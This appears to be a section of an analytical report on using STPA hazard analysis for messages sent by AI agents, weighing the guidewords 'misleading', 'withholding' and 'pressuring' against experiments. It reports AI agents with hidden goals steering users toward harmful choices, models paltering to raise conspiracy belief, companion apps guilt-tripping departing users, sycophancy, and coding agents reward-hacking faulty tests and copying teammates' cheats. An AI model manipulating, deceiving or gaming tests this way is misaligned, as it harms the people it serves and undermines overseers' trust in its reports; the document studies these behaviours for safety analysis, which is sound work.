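*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports results that look better, but they are for brake commands and so don't test content guidewords, which are for prose. GPT-4o drafted 50 unsafe control actions for the airliner's wheel brakes. Reviewers familiar with STPA judged 39 of them correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. The reviewers may have been lenient, since they also approved 49 of 50 loss scenarios, 22 of which concerned hazards from other systems, such as a satellite that can't collect data. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen this textbook example in training.

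### Whether coverage matters more than agreement

Defenders of the content guidewords can reply that wide coverage matters more in a hazard analysis than agreement between analysts. If only one analyst lists a threat of blame, the team can discuss the entry and delete it if it is wrong, but the team can't discuss an entry that every analyst left out.

There is some support for this. Dallat, Salmon and Goode, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, compared people's risk assessments with an expert analysis. Individuals did poorly, but their pooled lists did significantly better. Subject matter experts reviewed the entries that had counted as false alarms and found that some might be real risks. Qi and colleagues likewise found that ChatGPT missed some of the published human entries when it worked alone, but found all of them and more when experts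 checked its answers at each step.

A small calculation shows why an inconsistent guideword can still be worth having. Suppose an analyst has a 5% chance of thinking of the blame email without the word "pressuring" and a 40% chance with it. If five analysts work separately, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23 without the word, and

1 − 0.60⁵ ≈ 0.92 with it.

Most analysts would still miss the email, so their lists would agree poorly, but at least one member of the team would nearly always catch it. The actual gain from using a team is probably smaller, because analysts with the same training tend to miss the same things.

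The CAST study makes the case against pooling. If individual analyses are unreliable, combining them adds false alarms as well as real findings. For a hazard table, the main drawback is the extra review time. If each of five analysts adds 20 doubtful entries and each entry takes ten minutes to review, the team needs about 17 hours. That seems reasonable to protect a district's water supply, but the review would be a heavy burden for an agent that sends hundreds of kinds of message.

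I find the reply convincing for the table, where people review every entry, but not for a filter that blocks emails automatically. Suppose one email in 100 is pressuring, and the filter catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 emails, it would block 90 pressuring emails and 495 harmless ones.

The utility can avoid part of this problem by having the filter apply specific rules instead of the guideword. In the constructed example, "pressuring" led the analyst to a narrower rule, that the agent must not mention blame. People and software should agree much more easily on whether an email mentions blame than on whether it is pressuring. If the analysts write specific rules like this one, they can tolerate some disagreement over the guideword.

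### Testing teams with and without the words

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) offers a partial model for testing the guidewords. It compares STPA with fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the failures behind it, and with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which works forwards from each part's possible failures. Participants were more effective with STPA, but took 22 minutes longer on average than with FMEA. A test of the guidewords would also have to control for time, because people may find more hazards by working longer.

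A test like the one proposed for the command and feedback labels could use perhaps 20 teams, all given the same agent, control structure, list of hazards and number of hours. Half would use only the four standard types. The rest would also get the three content guidewords, with definitions and a few settled borderline cases. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had the guidewords would match the entries by meaning. They would count the dangers each team found and its wrong entries, and measure how much the teams' entries overlapped within each group. A separate panel should draw up the list of dangers to look for, without using the guidewords.

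Each participant would then label the same set of messages alone, with the relevant facts supplied. Each guideword should fit roughly half of the messages, because kappa can be distorted when a label almost always or almost never applies. The organisers could then calculate kappa separately for false statements, misleading true ones, omissions and pressure, and give the same messages to current language models to label.

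If the teams with the guidewords found more dangers, and mostly the same ones as each other, it would be fair to call the guidewords systematic. If those teams found more dangers but different ones from each other, the utility should still use the guidewords, with several analysts working separately and pooling their lists. The teams with the guidewords might also find more threats but fewer leaked diagnoses. The utility would then need to add a guideword such as "disclosing", or have some of its analysts work without the list.

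## Whether the content guidewords pick out the messages that cause harm

Analysts could agree perfectly on how to apply a guideword and still flag the wrong messages. The guidewords are useful only if flagged messages cause more harm than unflagged ones, and if few harmful messages are left unflagged by all three.

Several recent experiments measured how messages from AI changed people's beliefs and decisions. None of the researchers used "misleading", "withholding" and "pressuring" as a set, so matching their results to the guidewords takes some judgement. Most of the experiments also studied opinions, purchases or quiz answers, where a change in belief or decision is only a rough proxy for a hazard.

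### An agent with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make hypothetical decisions with help from an agent built on GPT-4o. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For products, the harmful options were a likely scam, something over budget, and something cheap with a costly subscription. Participants rated the options before and after talking with the agent for at least ten turns.

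One agent only tried to help. A second had the hidden goal of steering the participant to a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

| Agent | Switched to a harmful product | Switched to a harmful way of coping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 28% | 13% |
| Hidden goal | 61% | 42% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 60% | 42% |

(For products, the paper's abstract gives 36% for the neutral agent and 62% for the second, which is still a large gap.)

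The list of tactics made almost no difference, but tactics may still matter, because the second agent was free to think of its own.

The third agent's tactics were mostly pleasant. It used "pleasure induction", an appeal to positive emotions, in 30% of its replies about products and 46% of those about emotional problems. It used guilt trips in 2% and 5%, and urgency in at most 3%. An analyst who took "pressuring" to mean threats and guilt would have flagged very few of these replies. The full definition would cover more of them, but enjoyment is often a relevant reason to buy something, so the analyst would still have to judge each reply individually.

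"Withholding" fits both manipulative agents because neither revealed its goal. The agents scored points when a participant chose badly, and most people would probably discount a recommendation if they knew that about the adviser. Participants therefore needed to know the goal when deciding. An analyst could easily overlook this omission, because participants had already read descriptions of all four options and no product information was missing. Most participants also found the manipulative agents helpful. In the product decisions, 13% of those who talked with the second agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% for the third.

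### More manipulative cues, similar results

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study by Google DeepMind, using its model Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India to consider a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. One group talked with a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt. A second group talked with a model that had a covert goal but was told not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

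The published counts give the share of people who began on the opposite side and changed to the one that the model or the cards favoured:

| Topic | Cards | Model with a covert goal | Model told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, the model told to manipulate used at least one cue in 30% of its replies, compared with 9% for the other model. It changed the minds of 49% of people, compared with 46% for the other model, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. A filter that blocked replies containing these cues would have stopped over three times as many from the first model, even though that model changed hardly any more minds. Instructions to manipulate did make a difference in the supplement conversations, but Akbulut and colleagues counted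 cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear which messages were responsible.

The study looked for eight cues. Guilt and social conformity fit "pressuring", false promises fit "misleading", and exaggerated dangers and false urgency fit both. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned a group or cast doubt on the person's sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

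Everyone in the study received one-sided information by design, but none of the eight cues is an omission. The guideword "withholding" would have applied equally to the cards and the conversations, so it can't explain why the conversations usually changed more minds.

STPA assumes the worst case, so a safety analyst should keep "pressuring" despite these averages. An appeal to guilt that fails with most people could still persuade one tired engineer to restart a damaged pump. The averages matter more for a filter that blocks messages automatically.

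### True statements that mislead

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that false statements may not be what persuades people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, versus 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. The more checkable claims a model made, the more it tended to persuade.

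The most persuasive set-ups were also less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The guideword "misleading" would flag many of these conversations, but the falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it did not become significantly more persuasive. This was a weak test because the instruction increased the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

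In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of false statements more directly. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model. When GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When it had to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points.

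Part of this drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because the accurate facts led it to argue against the theory. Belief fell in those conversations. Where the model did argue for the theory, the effect was 64% of the original, although fact-checking software rated only about 6% of the claims in this version of the experiment as false. The model appears to have chosen suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them, which is called paltering.

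The 64% figure is uncertain because the model may have been more willing to argue for theories that were easier to support. Even so, it is the best evidence here for asking what false belief a reader could form from true statements. A program that checked each claim separately would have passed nearly all of them. The guideword "withholding" also fits, since adding the missing context might have prevented the false belief.

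The experiments also cast doubt on counting falsehoods as a measure of danger. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave several newer models permission to invent evidence. About 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims in support of the conspiracy theories were false, compared with 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Yet Claude raised belief more, by 23 points compared with Gemini's 16, though the margins of error overlap slightly.

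A false belief also didn't always lead to action. None of the models made people significantly more willing to publish a post supporting the theory, even when their private belief in it had risen sharply. An analyst would flag these conversations if the concern is what people believe, but might pass them if it is only what people post.

Writers can also mislead without leaving anything out. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how models distort facts they are given, draws on earlier research showing that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers affect how important a fact seems. For example, the maintenance agent could give the pump's vibration limit, but only after two sentences of good news. An analyst who checks only whether the email includes each fact would miss this.

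Leaving something out is not always harmful either. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a program that shows a decision-maker information only when doing so is expected to reduce the risk of a bad decision by more than a set threshold. On standard datasets, this led to better results than showing everything or nothing, which supports tying "withholding" to a particular decision, as the test of relevance does. In two studies with people, the program could also do better than letting them choose what to see, but the advantage varied between tasks. The researchers suggest that people may follow information less closely when it arrives automatically than when they have asked for it. If so, an engineer who asks for the limit may take it more seriously than one who receives it in every email.

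### Pressure when a user says goodbye

The clearest evidence that pressure works comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), GPT-4o played the user in conversations with six popular apps and then said goodbye. The apps responded to 37% of 1,200 farewells with an emotionally manipulative message. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of anger or curiosity rather than enjoyment.

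"Pressuring" clearly fits a reply such as "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave". It also fits "Before you go, there's something I want to tell you", though less obviously, because this reply contains no threat or appeal to guilt. "Withholding" doesn't fit the second reply, even though the chatbot is holding information back, because the user doesn't need that information to decide whether to leave.

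These messages may have worked better than the appeals to guilt in the DeepMind study because it is easier to keep somebody for another minute than to change their view of a policy. An extra minute isn't a hazard in itself, so an analyst would have to link the message to a loss, such as a teenager regularly going without sleep. The tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app, so they may not increase use in the long run.

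Flagging such messages might help the people who receive them as well as the analyst. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), some participants used an interface that exposed an agent's manipulative tactics. The agent changed their beliefs less than it changed other participants' beliefs, and they trusted its advice less, even after everyone had learned its real goal. But trust in AI in general fell in both groups, so a utility that showed such flags to its engineers would need to check that they still heeded genuine warnings.

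### Flattery and agreement

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. An analyst examining the replies one at a time might have found most of them harmless. Deleting particular messages would have achieved little, so OpenAI had to change how the model chose its replies in general.

Experiments show why excessive agreement can still be a safety problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people talked to a model about a personal conflict. Those who talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher on how right they had been and half a point lower on how likely they were to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

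It isn't obvious which guideword fits a reply like "You were right to walk out." The reply is misleading if the user was wrong, but the model usually can't know that from one side of the story. "Withholding" may be more useful, because its question covers facts that a message doesn't mark as unknown. If the model writes "I have only heard your side", it gives the user a reason to hesitate without having to judge who was right.

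Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, also found signs that flattery persuades. They looked at conversations in which an AI adviser argued for an answer to a reasoning question and the participant at first disagreed. The odds that the adviser won the participant over were about 2.5 times as high if its first message contained flattery. The adviser also succeeded more often when it made misleading statements, but less often when it appealed to authority. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so the adviser may have used more flattery with people who were easier to persuade.

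Their advisers rarely misled people with true statements alone. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained a misleading statement but no false one, so a check for false statements would have caught nearly every conversation that "misleading" flagged. Costello and colleagues found the opposite with a model instructed to be accurate. The guideword "misleading" is probably most useful for agents whose developers have stopped them from lying.

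### Wrong advice and missing feedback

Jones and colleagues also show how much the harm from a false message depends on its context. In one of their experiments, each participant discussed five questions with the same AI adviser. On the first four, the adviser was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the participant was confident about. The table shows how often it succeeded.

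| Did participants learn the correct answer after each question? | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row isn't statistically significant. Participants who never learned the correct answers followed an adviser who gave only bad advice roughly as often as one who gave only good advice.

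The guideword "misleading" would apply to the final argument in all four groups, but it couldn't show that the argument was three times as effective in one group as in another. The analyst can record this information in the context part of an STPA entry, using conditions such as "while the reader has no way to check the advice" or "after a long run of correct advice", which can matter as much as the wording.

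Patients often have no quick way to check medical advice. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), physicians assessed chatbots' answers to patients and found some of them unsafe. Such ratings identify dangerous content but don't measure how many patients would act on it.

Medical advice also shows that an analyst has to read "withholding" broadly. Suppose a patient asks how much ibuprofen to take for back pain, and the chatbot correctly gives the usual adult dose. The patient also takes warfarin, a blood thinner that makes ibuprofen risky. The chatbot hasn't concealed anything it knew, but it could have asked about other medicines, and the answer would have changed the decision. "Everything the agent could find out" therefore has to include what it could learn by asking the reader.

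### When the recipient is a program

AI agents also read each other's messages. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so that correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed them not to write code aimed at passing particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code. Software labelled each entry "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it hadn't.

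Most of the 17 experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other models varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

None of the guidewords is an obvious fit for the record. The record is accurate, since the software did accept the code. "Misleading" comes closest, because "accepted" implies that the cheat is allowed although the instructions forbid it. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Among agents that saw no earlier cheat, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and were not told this.

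If this false belief were the only cause, correcting it should have stopped the cheating. Vaid tested several small changes to what gpt-5.6-luna agents could read:

| Change | Cheated without the change | Cheated with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A line says that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note admits that the test is faulty | 95% | 81% |
| An honest agent's note in the record explains why it gave up | 96% | 93% |
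| An honest agent posts a warning in the team chat | 64% | 21% |
| The cheater recommends the cheat in the team chat | 64% | 63% |

The starting rates in the last two rows are lower because those records had no "accepted" labels.

Most agents still cheated after reading that the acceptance had been reversed. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats also cheated. Vaid suggests that the record also gives agents a method that works when every honest solution has failed. The suggested fourth guideword, "disclosing", would cover this better than the other three.

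An analyst looking for pressure would have focused on the wrong message, the cheater's recommendation in the chat, which is the nearest thing here to peer pressure but had no effect. Even honest work could do harm, since 14% of agents who saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record. The best candidate for a guideword here is "withholding", because nobody had told the agents that the test was wrong.

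STPA's standard types fit the record better than they fit persuasive conversations. An analyst could write "The test software labels code as accepted while the code contains answers to specific tests" under "provided" without interpreting any prose. The remedy is close to Vaid's recommendation to accept code only after it has also passed hidden tests. The rejected cheats would need a second entry, because the problem there is that teammates are shown the code at all. Vaid proposes testing whether removing such code from the record stops the cheats from spreading.

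The results may not apply to other kinds of work. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

### What the results imply for the four views

The experiments with people provide little evidence that the four standard types are enough. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, the helpful and manipulative agents sent messages at similar points in the conversation. Only the content differed, so an analyst can't use "provided" to tell them apart. The types work better for the fixed labels in Vaid's record.

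Splitting messages into fields would also have worked for Vaid's record, which has one field for the label and one for the code. Changing either could affect how many agents cheated. The method would do worse on a conversation about a conspiracy theory in which nearly every claim is accurate, unless the analyst had already listed the missing context as a field.

Of the three content guidewords, "misleading" and "withholding" are better supported than "pressuring", mainly by the experiments by Costello and colleagues. The evidence for "pressuring" is mixed, since guilt kept people chatting but was associated with fewer changed minds in the policy conversations. "Pressuring" is still worth keeping for a worst-case analysis. The results also support adding "disclosing" as a guideword and looking for charm as well as threats.

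These results give the most support to the view that a message should be judged by its effects, because neither the number of manipulative cues nor the number of false claims reliably predicted what people did. But the researchers needed hundreds or thousands of participants to learn this. An agent can't run an experiment before each email, so developers would still need some way to decide which messages to test.

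None of these experiments measures what share of the harm comes from messages that the guidewords flag. To find out, analysts could use the guidewords to label 40 versions of the pump email before anyone else reads them. People with suitable training would then play the duty engineer in a simulation, each receiving one version at random. The harm from a version would be the increase in restarts over an email that clearly gives the reading, the limit and the repair status. With 100 readers for each version, the test could detect increases of roughly 20 percentage points. It would need about 4,000 people, fewer than half as many as the DeepMind study recruited, but trained engineers are much harder to find than online volunteers.

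Suppose ten of the versions each raised the restart rate by 30 points and the rest had no effect. If the guidewords flagged eight of those ten and 12 of the harmless versions, they would catch 80% of the harm, but 60% of their flags would be false alarms. An analyst would probably accept those rates for a hazard table but not for a filter. The researchers could then remove the flagged part of each email and test it again, much as Vaid changed one line of a record at a time. If restarts fell, the guideword would have identified the part of the email that raised the restart rate.
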